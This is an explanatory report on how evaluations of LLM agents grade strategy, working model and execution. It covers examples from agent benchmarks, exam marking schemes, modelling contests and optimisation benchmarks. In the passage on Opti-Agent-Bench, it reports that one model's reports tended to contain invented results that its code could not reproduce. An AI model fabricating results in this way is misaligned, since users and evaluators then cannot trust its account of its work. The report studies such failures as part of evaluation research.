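# How evaluations of LLM agents separate sound strategy from flawed implementation

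## Strategy, working model and execution, and how each is graded

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue and answer text. An LLM agent uses such a model to work on a task over many steps. The model calls a tool, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's database, and uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes or runs out of time. Developers measure agents by running them on sets of tasks and scoring each attempt. The grader, which assigns the score, may be a program, a person or another language model.

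An agent can choose a bad approach, choose a good one but misunderstand the problem, or get both right and carry out the work badly. Graders treat these failures unevenly.

Suppose a bakery asks an agent to plan the morning rounds for its electric vans. The agent has a table of distances between shops, in miles, and the maker's data sheet, which gives the vans' range as 160 kilometres on one charge. It chooses route optimisation, a standard method in which a program searches for the order of stops that makes the shortest round, subject to limits such as the range. That is the right choice, but the agent reads the 160 kilometres as 160 miles. Its code runs without errors and produces a schedule that includes a 140-mile round, on which the van runs out of charge after about 99 miles.

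The agent's *strategy* is its high-level plan: which approach to take, and which subgoals to reach in what order. In the example, the strategy is to collect the distances, set up a routing problem with a range limit, solve it and write out the schedule. The agent's *working model*, which is distinct from the language model itself, is its representation of the problem: the variables, constraints, assumptions and rules that it treats as correct. The 160 miles is part of the working model. *Execution* is carrying out the strategy through code, calculations, tool calls or clicks. The working model and execution together make up the *implementation*.

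So the bakery's agent has a sound strategy and clean execution but a modelling error, which is a fault in the working model. The error is fatal, meaning that it makes the result unfit for its purpose. Unit errors are not always fatal. If the agent had misread the units of the whole distance table, and the vans had no range limit, every route's calculated length would have grown by the same factor and the same route would still have been the shortest.

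To place a failure in one of these layers, a grader needs the *trace*, which records the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and what it observed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent's trace may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

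Actions alone are often ambiguous. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied people and LLM agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions. They point out that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a false belief. They therefore recorded the human players thinking aloud, collected the agents' published reasoning, and sorted errors into nearly the same three layers: false beliefs about the rules, attempts that missed their goal, and inputs that differed from the intended ones. In 144 successful human runs, they counted 15 false beliefs, 1,002 failed attempts and 136 input errors. In 119 successful LLM runs, the counts were 593, 822 and 7. The difference in false beliefs is harder to interpret than the difference in input errors because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge,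 agents write their beliefs down as checkable claims and people mostly do not.

### Four combinations

Strategy and implementation can each be sound or flawed. The table gives a bakery example of each combination and shows how two graders would likely judge it. One uses outcome scoring, checking only whether the bakery's vans serve every shop and get home. The other reads the agent's plan.

| Strategy | Implementation | What the agent does | Outcome scoring | Reader of the plan |
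|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Optimises routes with a range of 160 km | Pass | High mark |
| Sound | Flawed | Optimises routes with a range of 160 miles | Fail | High mark |
| Flawed | Sound | Visits shops in alphabetical order, with the range right | Fail, unless the shops are few and close | Low mark |
| Flawed | Flawed | Visits shops in alphabetical order, with the range wrong | Fail, with the same exception | Low mark |

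The two graders disagree on the second row. The one that reads the plan gives the work more credit than a careful expert would. Whether the outcome check's zero is too low depends on what the score is for. Zero is the right score for a dispatcher who wants to know if the schedule is usable, but someone who wants to know if the agent can plan routes learns little from it, since the alphabetical agent also gets zero.

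Mixed cases occur in real runs. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores agents turn by turn, describes one run with a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38, in which the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. In another run, the agent kept to the goal and used its information well in the early turns, but then submitted an unverified output and scored 0.0. The process score covers more than strategy, but these runs show the same kind of mismatch.

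### What each grader has to go on

A test suite runs the agent's code on prepared inputs. For the bakery, it might check that every shop appears once and that no round exceeds the limit set in the code. The flawed script passes both tests because the second test uses the same wrong limit as the script. The script fails only if whoever wrote the tests took the correct limit, 160 kilometres, from the data sheet.

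Final-state checks assess what the agent changed. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), for instance, compares the database at the end of a run with the state that a correct run would leave. This detects damage that the agent never mentions, but does not show why it happened.

Human experts can read the trace, open the data sheet and rerun the code. Anthropic treats their judgement as the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model that does the grading, is cheaper. It usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and what it can detect depends on what the designers show it.

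*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 tasks in which agents handle customer records and transactions for a business. An LLM judge receives only the user's instruction and the agent's visible replies, while programs check the tool calls, their order and the final records. One agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its replies, its tool calls and their order all passed, but the check on the final records failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Across four systems, grading the replies alone gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the full set of checks.

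### Three hypotheses about uneven grading

One hypothesis is that graders over-credit flawed work because recognising a sound strategy takes less effort than finding an error in the code. The agent states its strategy in a sentence that any reader in the field would recognise, while the misread range is a single number that looks wrong only to someone who checks it. A grader who reads for plausibility will credit the strategy and miss the error. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI marked physics answers: the typical over-credited answer was wrong but structurally plausible. Supplying the correct solution reduced those errors, since the AI marker then had a number to compare against. It did not help with correct answers in an unexpected form, and the number of under-credited answers rose from 9 to 12.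 If effort is the cause, LLM judges should over-credit less when they have a reference result or instructions to check particular constraints.

Outcome scoring has a different weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish a slip from a wrong approach. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* observes that a pass or fail does not show where a run broke. Correcting one number would fix the bakery's schedule, whereas the alphabetical one needs a new plan. Rigid checks can also fail work that contains no error. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, where the grader expected 96.124991… and penalised 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed the bugs and gave the model a less constrained scaffold (the software that lets it act as an agent), so rounding accounts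 for only some of the gain. If equal outcome scores can hide different kinds of failure, agents with the same score should score differently once they are given a correct plan or their slips are repaired.

The last hypothesis is about arithmetic. Most graders score several things and then combine them, and the combining rule can hide a failure or count it twice. In a weighted sum, good marks for the plan and the presentation can make up for a fatal range error, which is compensation. Banerjee and colleagues rule that out by multiplying. Each check *c* that a task declares returns 1 or 0, and success is the product

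$$Y = \prod_{c} c,$$

so one failed check brings the whole task to zero. The cost is that a near miss and a total failure now score the same. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components: a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at once.

Double counting occurs when a rubric deducts separately for several consequences of one mistake. The misread range makes the routes, the arrival times and the cost estimate wrong, so a rubric with a line for each would deduct three times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) avoids this by instructing the model that analyses a run to name a single root cause and not to count its downstream symptoms separately.

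Line-by-line marking can also be too generous. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another, to a graph that the student had defined wrongly. The right mark for the argument was zero, because the theorem proves nothing when applied to the wrong graph. An LLM grader that added up the rubric items independently missed this. If the rule for combining marks caused the error, changing that rule should change which work ranks higher, even when the individual marks stay the same.

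### Method marks and error carried forward

School examiners have long marked method and accuracy separately. The *General Marking Guidance* from Pearson Edexcel, an English examining body, defines *method marks* as marks for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". *Accuracy marks* are for correct results, and a candidate can earn them only after earning the relevant method marks.

*Physics* (2022), the Scottish Qualifications Authority's rules for examiners, allots three marks to a standard calculation: one for choosing a suitable relationship, one for substituting the values and one for the final answer with its unit. One sample question, similar to the bakery's case, asks how far a car travels in 1.5 minutes at 8.0 metres per second. A candidate who forgets to convert minutes to seconds and multiplies 8.0 by 1.5 gets 12 metres, which is wrong by a factor of 60, but still earns two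 of the three marks.

The rules are much harsher on a wrong approach. A candidate can get the right speed for a swinging pendulum from equations that hold only for steady acceleration in a straight line, but SQA awards no marks for this. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, followed the same principle when they marked LLMs' solutions to university problems, and gave zero to a correct final value that a model had forced out of flawed steps.

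Grading strategy separately from execution depends on visible working, because without it an examiner can score only the outcome. When the correct answer is a resistance of 5.0 Ω, SQA gives no marks to a candidate who writes only "4.0 Ω", two marks to one who reaches 4.0 Ω after a correct formula and substitution, and all three to one who writes only "5.0 Ω".

Under *error carried forward*, a later step earns credit if it is right given an earlier mistake. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* explains that this keeps a learner from losing marks more than once for the same error. In an SQA example, a 450-kilogram car accelerates from rest to 15 metres per second in 9.0 seconds. The candidate uses 5.0 seconds by mistake, finds an acceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared instead of about 1.7, and gets one mark out of three. In the next part, which asks for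 the force, the candidate multiplies 450 by the wrong acceleration and writes 1,400 newtons instead of 750, but gets full marks.

SQA extends this protection to a wrong final answer from an earlier part, but not to a wrong intermediate value, so a candidate who starts with the wrong radius for the Earth loses two marks in the first part of a question and two more in the next. Pearson Edexcel treats a misread question leniently only if the misreading doesn't change the question's character or make it materially easier.

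Exam marks certify what a person knows. That person will go on to solve other problems, and no one acts on the exam answer itself, so a sound method with a slip in it deserves most of the credit. A bakery has to use its schedule, and grading it this way would give two marks out of three to a schedule that loses the bakery a van.

Some designers of LLM judges have borrowed the rule. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark on German law, instructs its judge not to punish one error twice and to assess later argument on the premise of the student's own interim result. But applying such a rule takes judgement. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges mark 224 real high-school mathematics answers, then examined 64 cases in which one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was at least two points away from the human expert. The most common cause, in 26 cases, was that the judge misjudged how serious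 an error was, often by giving follow-through credit for reasoning that was not there. A second human marker matched the first exactly on 82% of a sample of 50 answers. None of the four judges, all models from around the end of 2025, matched the first marker exactly on more than 38% of the full set.

### Where the boundary blurs

Researchers draw the lines between the layers in different places. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts missing constraints as planning deficits, while this report counts them as modelling errors. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, sort 841 errors in 148 agent traces into reasoning, planning and system execution, which resemble the layers used here but divide errors differently. They class choosing the wrong tool as a reasoning error, and they include faults outside the agent's control, such as a service's limit on requests, under system execution.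 Counts of "planning errors" from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

Assumptions are the hardest to classify. Suppose the bakery's agent assumes that vans can recharge at any shop. This belongs to the working model because it is a claim about the world, but it also determines the approach, since the agent can plan a few long rounds with charging stops and needs many short ones without them. A grader could mark it down as a bad strategy or a bad model with equal justification, and one using a rubric with a line for each might deduct points for both. One workable test is whether correcting the error would change the plan. If the agent replaces 160 miles with 160 kilometres, the plan stays the same and it only has to run its code again. If it removes the charging stops, it has to plan the rounds differently, so the strategy was also at fault.

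## Modelling contests: good marks for reports whose models fail

In a mathematical modelling contest, teams receive a loosely described real-world problem, such as tracking aircraft from radar data. They choose their own assumptions, build a model, solve it by computer and submit a report within days. Contest judges rank teams on the report alone, and *ModelingAgent* (2025) had LLM judges do the same. This favours LLMs, which write fluent reports whether or not their mathematical models work.

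Early evaluations gave agents' reports flattering scores. In *MM-Agent*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that analyses a problem, formulates a model, solves it and writes the report. They ran it with GPT-4o on 111 problems from the MCM/ICM, an international student contest, and reported scores 11.88% above those of human expert solutions. The pipeline also helped two student teams finish in the top 2% of a real contest, though the students worked on the problem too. The rubric for the 111 problems scored every report on problem analysis, modelling rigour, practicality and analysis of results, whatever the problem. *Sci-Mind* (2026) still used the same four scores, each from 1 to 10.

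In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that such scores mostly measure presentation. They wrote a separate rubric for each problem and compared both kinds of scoring with human marks.

### A rubric for each problem

The evaluation uses 97 problems from China's Postgraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling, where 1.0 to 1.5% of participants win gold medals. The scoring has four steps.

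1. An LLM splits each problem into subtasks, and experts revise the list until it covers everything the problem asks for. The radar problem has four: clean up the measurements, estimate each target's motion, match observations to targets and predict where the targets will go.
2. For each subtask, an LLM drafts criteria for seven stages: identifying the problem, formulating it, developing assumptions, constructing the model, solving it, writing the code and analysing the results. Each stage has three to five criteria, whose points add up to 100. Experts check these too.
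3. An LLM judge reads the report and scores it on every criterion, citing the text as evidence. It must treat anything that the report does not state as absent.
4. The criterion scores are combined into scores out of 10 for each stage and for the whole report.

Each criterion is a necessary condition for completing its stage. One criterion for the radar problem, which the generic rubric lacks, is that the report converts the problem's angle convention into the one that standard mathematical functions use. A report that skips this conversion can describe an excellent tracking method and still put the targets in the wrong places.

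The seven stages do not match the division into strategy, working model and execution. Solving and coding are execution, and assumptions belong to the working model. But model construction covers both choosing a mathematical approach and specifying its variables and equations, so no stage is marked on strategy alone.

### Agreement with human markers

Three students with medals from modelling contests, two of them PhD candidates, marked the LLM-written reports. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports rather than from the markers or from noise. For *n* reports and *k* markers, their version is

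$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{R-E}{R+(k-1)E+k(C-E)/n}.$$

*R* measures how far the reports' average scores differ, *C* how far the markers differ in generosity, and *E* the variation that neither explains. An ICC of 1 means the markers gave each report identical scores, and a value near 0 means almost no agreement.

Suppose a person gives three reports scores of 3, 5 and 7. If a second marker gives them 5, 7 and 9, the ranking is the same but every score is two points too high, and the ICC is 0.67. If the second marker gives all three reports an 8, the ICC is 0.

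The problem-specific scores had an ICC of 0.673 with the students' overall judgements, while the generic scores had an ICC of 0.012. Most of the generic scores fell between about 6.5 and 8.5, including those for reports with obvious faults.

However, the students marked against the same criteria as the automatic grader. Their agreement with it shows that an LLM and a person apply one checklist in similar ways, but not that the checklist captures what makes a good contest entry. The comparison also put the generic rubric at a disadvantage, because its scores were compared with marks from a different checklist. In a fairer test, experts would mark without either rubric, or the scores would be compared with the contest's own awards. The bunching is stronger evidence against the generic rubric because it does not depend on the students' marks.

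Studies outside modelling contests also support using specific rubrics. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests agents on financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised an LLM judge's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.62, though the judge's scores were still too high. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that LLM judges give higher scores and disagree more without a rubric for the particular exam. With one, small judges give the same scores as expensive ones. But nearly all the benefit of those rubrics comes from the official answer, which a contest rubric can't include because an open-ended modelling problem has none.

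### A report that solved a different problem

One contest problem asked for predictions of molecular properties and prescribed part of the method. Teams had to discard variables using fixed thresholds for missing values and variance, remove redundant variables, and select from the rest with a specified sequence of statistical techniques. An LLM-written report replaced these steps with thresholds that adapted to the data, a clustering method and a hybrid model. Each choice was reasonable by itself, but the report neither showed that the substitutes were equivalent nor examined how they affected the result.

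Under the generic rubric, the report scored 9.5 for problem analysis, practicality and results, and 8.5 for rigour. Under the problem-specific rubric, the failure showed up in the second of four subtasks, where the report scored 9 for identifying the problem and 8.5 for formulating it, but 0.5 for constructing the model. Model construction scored 8.7 and 9 on the last two subtasks.

Liu, Huang and colleagues present cases like this as evidence of a "comprehension–execution gap", in which LLMs understand problems but fail to carry out the solution. That label doesn't quite fit here, because restoring the prescribed techniques would change the plan, so the strategy was also at fault by the test at the end of the previous section. The high mark for problem identification shows that the report described the task correctly, but choosing an acceptable approach is a different skill.

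The problem-specific rubric also lets high scores at some stages offset failure at others. A plain average of this report's stage scores is 5.0, far below its generic marks. But another report, on swelling around a haematoma, averages 7.2 even though it had no executable implementation and omitted several required outputs. The average hides this failure, which is visible in the seven separate scores because code never rises above 3.1. If every criterion is necessary, averaging is the wrong way to combine them. Multiplying pass-or-fail checks, as Banerjee and colleagues do for customer-record tasks, would give the report zero.

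### Which stages score lowest

The introduction of *How Far Are We?* reports near-expert performance in understanding problems, but scores of about 4 to 6 out of 10 for assumptions, model construction and solving, and 2 to 3 for code and result analysis. The study scored no human-written reports, so "near-expert" is an interpretation of high marks. The results section differs on the late stages, where scores for solving, code and result analysis often average "around 5.0 or below".

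The detailed scores suggest that 2 to 3 is about right for code but too low for result analysis. Across the twelve subtasks that the appendix reports in full, the averages are 8.2 for identification, 8.2 for formulation, 7.0 for assumptions, 7.4 for model construction, 5.7 for solving, 1.7 for code and 4.1 for result analysis. These subtasks come from three reports chosen for their high generic scores, so they may not be typical.

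The study's failure statistics cover many more subtasks. For each model, they give the share of low-scoring subtasks (those below 8) that had each type of fault. The table's totals are inferred from these shares and are the smallest that fit. For example, the five shares for DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's code match 208, 159, 43, 22 and 1 out of 275.

| Subtasks scoring below 8 | Assumptions | Model construction | Model solving | Code | Result analysis |
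|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80 | 16 | 87 | 210 | 165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 175 | 53 | 142 | 275 | 216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 179 | 66 | 154 | 300 | 224 |
| o4-mini | 313 | 125 | 304 | 378 | 372 |

For all four models, code has the most low scores and model construction the fewest, so the range of 4 to 6 looks too low for model construction. If the judge scored the same subtasks at every stage, at least 222 of DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's 275 or more subtasks scored 8 or higher for construction, which puts its average at about 6.5 or higher. Assumptions come before construction but do worse, which contradicts the results section's claim that scores fall steadily from stage to stage.

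Wrong approaches were rare among the recorded faults. An unsuitable solution method appears in 0.7 to 2.6% of low scores for solving, and unrealistic assumptions in at most 1.3% of low scores for assumptions. Far more often, the report had not tested an assumption or had left out part of the model or solution. This supports the idea that LLMs choose sensible approaches and implement them badly, but the method of grading contributes to the pattern. The judge's instructions tell it to look for missing formulas, definitions and steps, and a grader that looks for gaps will mostly report gaps. (The percentages are also rough, because the appendix's text often disagrees with its tables. Unchecked assumptions account for 78 to 83% of low scores in one and 67 to 74% in the other.)

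A complete and clearly written model with a wrong number could pass such a check. The bakery's 160-mile range would meet a criterion that only required the report to state a range limit, and would fail only if the criterion specified 160 kilometres.

### What a low code score means

The judge ran no programs. It cited the absence of any usable code in the report for between 58 and 89% of the low code scores, depending on the LLM. Most of these scores therefore reflect a missing program and are little evidence of whether the LLM could have written a working one. Mismatches between the code and the mathematical model appear in fewer than 0.5% of cases, but the judge could only detect them in reports that included code.

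The pipeline may explain part of this. Liu, Huang and colleagues used the report-writing framework from *MM-Agent* for every model, with its prompts translated into Chinese. Using the same pipeline makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes the results depend on that pipeline. A pipeline that required a program, ran it and returned the errors could raise the code scores without changing the language model.

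The pipeline also gave every model an ordered list of subtasks that the experts had checked. Dividing a problem into subgoals is part of strategy, so the list helped the models with strategy but not with execution. This probably widened the gap between the early and late stages.

Reading a report without running its code also leaves invented results undetected. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business optimisation problems, assesses the modelling and the report separately, and treats stated results that the submitted code cannot reproduce as a failure of the report. All five models it tested scored low on modelling. Some reported their mediocre results faithfully, while Kimi-K2.5's reports tended to contain invented ones. A judge that sees only the text could easily prefer the invented results.

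The models in *How Far Are We?* date from 2025 or earlier. Among Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones understood problems better but were hardly better at solving them, coding or analysing results. This size comparison covers only one model family and one pipeline, and newer agents that run and correct their own code could behave differently.

### Newer agents with a terminal

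*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 18 contest problems from 2023 to 2025, half from China's CUMCM and half from the international MCM. Each agent gets the problem, its data and a computer terminal without internet access, and has four hours to return a file of results. A program compares the agent's numbers for the final question with those in award-winning papers and gives no marks for prose. An answer scores zero if it breaks a constraint that the program can check.

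All seven agents returned a scoreable file for all 18 problems, so there were few of the missing results that dominated the earlier study. The feasibility check rejected only seven results, mostly solar power plant designs that produced less than the required 60 megawatts or had mirrors mounted too low. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 64.58% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 63.11%. DeepSeek-Flash, which cost about a hundredth as much to run, averaged 59.81%. These percentages measure closeness to award-winning answers and cannot be compared with the earlier scores out of 10.

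GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9% on the Chinese problems and 46.2% on the more open-ended international ones. Some of the low scores reflect the scoring rather than the modelling. One problem asks whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of eleven award-winning papers conclude that it does and one that it doesn't, so an agent scores 0.909 for answering yes and 0.091 for answering no. Wu and colleagues say they exclude such split problems from headline rankings, but the 64.58% average includes this one. In another problem, which didn't specify a scale, an agent lost marks for reporting a sustainability score on a scale of 0 to 100 when the reference used a scale of about 1.

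Contest judges can also miss a fatal error in a human report. A 2024 problem describes a "bench dragon", a long chain of linked benches that people carry in a procession, and asks how fast its head can move if no handle may exceed 2 metres per second. An award-winning paper answered 1.406 metres per second. The team's approach was sound, but in executing it they calculated speeds only at whole seconds and missed the moment when one handle would reach 2.257 metres per second, breaking the problem's main constraint. The agents found the right answer, 1.246 metres per second.

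Checking only the paper's reported numbers would not have caught this. The paper also gives the ratio of the fastest handle's speed to the head's speed as 1.422, and multiplying that by 1.406 gives 2.0, which is the limit. The ratio was wrong, but finding that out required recalculating the motion between whole seconds.

Wu and colleagues originally used the paper's answer as their reference, which penalised twelve models for answering correctly. They corrected the reference after an audit, but the four agents with published scores for each problem all get 83.4% on this problem, presumably because the scoring averages closeness to every award-winning paper and some of those papers have the wrong answer.

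## Optimisation problems: a right answer from a wrong model

The contest judges in the previous section read reports and ran no code, even when they scored each stage separately. Researchers who test LLMs on optimisation problems usually do run the code, but they compare only one number with a reference answer and don't look at the mathematical model behind it.

In an optimisation problem, the goal is to find the best decision, such as the cheapest delivery plan, within given limits. The LLM reads a description in ordinary language and writes a model with three parts: *decision variables* for the quantities to choose, an *objective* to maximise or minimise, and *constraints* that every acceptable decision must satisfy. It then writes code that passes the model to a *solver*, a program that searches for the best values of the variables.

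Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns $30 and takes two hours of carpentry and one of painting. A chair earns $20 and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 10 hours of carpentry, 8 hours of painting and cushions for 7 chairs. If it makes *t* tables and *c* chairs, the model is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & 30t+20c\\ \text{subject to}\quad & 2t+c\le 10,\quad t+c\le 8,\quad c\le 7,\quad t,c\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

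The best plan is 2 tables and 6 chairs, which uses all the working hours, leaves one cushion over and earns $180.

The strategy here is to write a linear model and give it to a solver. The variables, objective and constraints are the working model, and the code is the execution. Almost any LLM will choose this strategy, so most of the failures in this section are in implementation.

### One number as the test

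The usual score is *execution accuracy*, the share of problems on which the solver's optimal value matches the reference value. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, write the condition as

$$z(\mathcal{C},\theta)=z^{*},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the code, $\theta$ is one set of data and $z^{*}$ is the true optimum for those data.

Suppose an LLM leaves out the cushion limit, *c* ≤ 7. The best plan needs only 6 cushions, so its model also returns 180 and passes. The next week the workshop has only 4 cushions. The true optimum is now 170, from 3 tables and 4 chairs, but the faulty model still returns 180 and a plan for 6 chairs, which the workshop can't make.

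Another LLM includes every constraint but types 12 hours of carpentry instead of 10. The solver returns 200, for 4 tables and 4 chairs, and the model fails. As with the bakery's misread range, correcting one number would repair the model. Execution accuracy still scores the model without the cushion limit higher, although its fault is harder to notice.

The test can also reject a correct model. If the LLM measures profit in cents, the plan is the same but the optimal value is 18,000 instead of 180. When the data allow no feasible plan, there is no optimal value to compare.

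### How often the value misleads

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 13 LLMs solve the same 484 problems. Experts in operations research then checked all 6,292 outputs, comparing each mathematical model with the problem description and each program with its mathematical model. Summing the paper's results for each LLM gives 4,788 outputs whose optimal value matched the reference, of which 580 (12%) contained a fault. That share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model fine-tuned for optimisation.

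Hidden faults also changed the ranking. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another small fine-tuned model, matched the reference most often, on 90.3% of problems, but ranked seventh for fully correct outputs, at 71.9%. Its developers trained it with rewards based on solver results, which may favour any formulation that reaches the right value. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because ORLM was trained on worked examples and had a larger share of hidden faults.

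Stronger LLMs probably make fewer of these errors. Li, Guo and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these problems were too easy for either LLM to make enough errors to study.

In this data set, every fully correct output also matched the reference value, so execution accuracy never marked a sound model as wrong. But the experts had kept only problems with clear descriptions and correct reference answers, and ordinary benchmarks are less reliable. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 experts searched seven benchmarks for errors and found faulty problems in all of them. The share of faulty problems ranged from at least 8% to at least 54%, the highest being in IndustryOR, a set of industrial cases. Some descriptions were illogical, some had parameters that made the problem unsolvable, and some reference answers were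 wrong.

*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) shows the effect in a small sample. A manual check of nine LLM-written models whose answers disagreed with the references in NLP4LP, one of these benchmarks, found that seven were correct. Many false failures may come from poor reference answers, which benchmark designers can fix. Better references would not eliminate false passes, because a wrong model can still produce the right value.

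### Comparing the models themselves

Another method ignores the optimal value and compares the LLM's model with a reference model. The NL4Opt competition did this by converting each model to a *canonical form*, in which matrices hold the coefficients of the objective and constraints. For the workshop, the objective becomes (30, 20) and the constraints become the rows (2, 1, 10), (1, 1, 8) and (0, 1, 7), where the last number is the limit. The model that omits the cushion constraint fails because it lacks the third row.

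Xiao and colleagues point out that the result is only a pass or a fail, so a model with one missing row scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. The comparison also has to match the variables in one model to those in the other, since two LLMs may name and order them differently.

*ORGEval* handles names and order by turning each model into a graph. It works in four steps.

1. Each variable and each constraint becomes a node. A line joins a variable to every constraint that contains it and carries the coefficient. Variable nodes record their objective coefficient and whether they must be whole numbers, and constraint nodes record their limit and direction.
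2. Every node gets a colour based on what it records. The program then recolours each node according to its own colour, its neighbours' colours and the coefficients on the lines between them, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. This is the *Weisfeiler–Lehman test*.
3. The program counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts for the two graphs differ, the models differ.
4. If the counts agree, the program checks a further condition before it accepts the models as equivalent.

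The last step is necessary because different graphs can have the same colour counts. Suppose the task is to choose as many of six items as possible, and six constraints each forbid one pair. The best choice contains three items if the forbidden pairs link all six items in a single ring, but only two if they form two separate triangles. In both models, every item appears in two constraints and every constraint contains two items, so the test gives all the items one colour and all the constraints another, and cannot distinguish the models.

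The further condition, which Wang and colleagues call *symmetric decomposable*, rules out such cases. Once all nodes with a unique colour are set aside, it must be possible to split the rest into groups that each contain exactly one node of every remaining colour, with no lines between groups. Wang and colleagues prove that when both models meet this condition, equal colour counts mean that the models are identical apart from the names and order of their variables and constraints. All their reference models meet it, so the program rejects any submission that doesn't. The workshop model meets it because all five of its nodes have unique colours.

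The benchmark keeps the data in a separate file, so the same model can be filled with different numbers. Across five random sets of data, *ORGEval* gave the same verdict every time. Comparing optimal values was much less dependable, because random data made more than 60% of the models infeasible and 5.89% of the remaining comparisons gave inconsistent verdicts. The graph test is also fast, taking 32 seconds on average for problems that no solver has yet solved.

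*ORGEval* gives consistent verdicts, but it rejects many correct models by design, because it treats two models as equivalent only if they differ just in naming and order. Adding a variable *s* for unused cushions and writing *c* + *s* = 7 would count as a different model, because Wang and colleagues want the formulation to follow the description closely. Doubling every number in a constraint also makes a model fail.

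| Workshop model | Optimal value | Execution accuracy | *ORGEval* | Sound for any data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| No cushion limit | 180 | Pass | Fail | No |
| 12 hours typed for 10 | 200 | Fail | Fail | Only after correcting the number |
| Profit in cents | 18,000 | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 4*t* + 2*c* ≤ 20 for the carpentry | 180 | Pass | Fail | Yes |

This strictness affects *ORGEval*'s scores for LLMs. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for first at 54.8%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.5% on structured descriptions, which state the decision variables and the objective, but 46.2% on unstructured ones. An LLM that has to choose its own variables is more likely to write a correct model in a different form, so part of that drop may come from correct models being marked wrong.

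### Marks for each component

In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) give partial credit by scoring variables, constraints and the objective separately. For constraints they calculate

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct constraints}}{\text{constraints written}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct constraints}}{\text{constraints in the reference}}.$$

They use the same two ratios for variables. To catch wrong numbers, they pair each constraint with its counterpart in the reference, evaluate both on 100 random inputs and take the root mean square of the differences.

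These scores distinguish the workshop model with a modelling error from the one with a mistyped number. The modelling error, leaving out the cushions, gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Typing 12 for 10 leaves both at 1, if the altered constraint still counts as a match, but produces a numerical error of 2 in one of the three constraints, which their formula turns into an overall error of about 1.15.

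Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math on four problems with six prompts each, for a total of 72 formulations. In their published results, 53 of the 72 matched the true optimum to two decimal places, but 12 of those 53 lacked at least one constraint. In one case, GPT-5 included only 40% of a diet-planning problem's constraints and still got the right optimal value.

Counting constraints penalises harmless and fatal differences equally. On a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, LLaMA 3.1 often added the condition that quantities cannot be negative. The condition was redundant because each quantity was already restricted to 0 or 1, but it lowered precision to 0.66. Omitting a constraint also lowers the score by the same amount whether the constraint is redundant or essential.

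Refai and Ahmed conclude that numerical error in the constraints is the most reliable predictor of the solver's result, with a correlation of 0.92 between that error and the *optimality gap*, the relative distance from the true optimum. Nearly all of this correlation comes from one run, in which a LLaMA 3.1 formulation of an aircraft-assignment problem had a constraint error of 37.63 and a gap of 160. No other run had a gap above 1. Without that run, the correlation in the published results falls to about 0.18. Constraint error is therefore useful for finding wrong coefficients, but a low value is a weak guide to whether the solver will reach the right answer.

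### Auditing the description, the model and the code

*OptArgus* is an LLM-based auditor that reads the description *P*, the mathematical model *M* and the solver code *S*. Li, Guo and colleagues define an output as correct only if it passes two tests:

$$R(P,M,S)=R_{\text{sym}}(P,M)\wedge R_{\text{imp}}(M,S).$$

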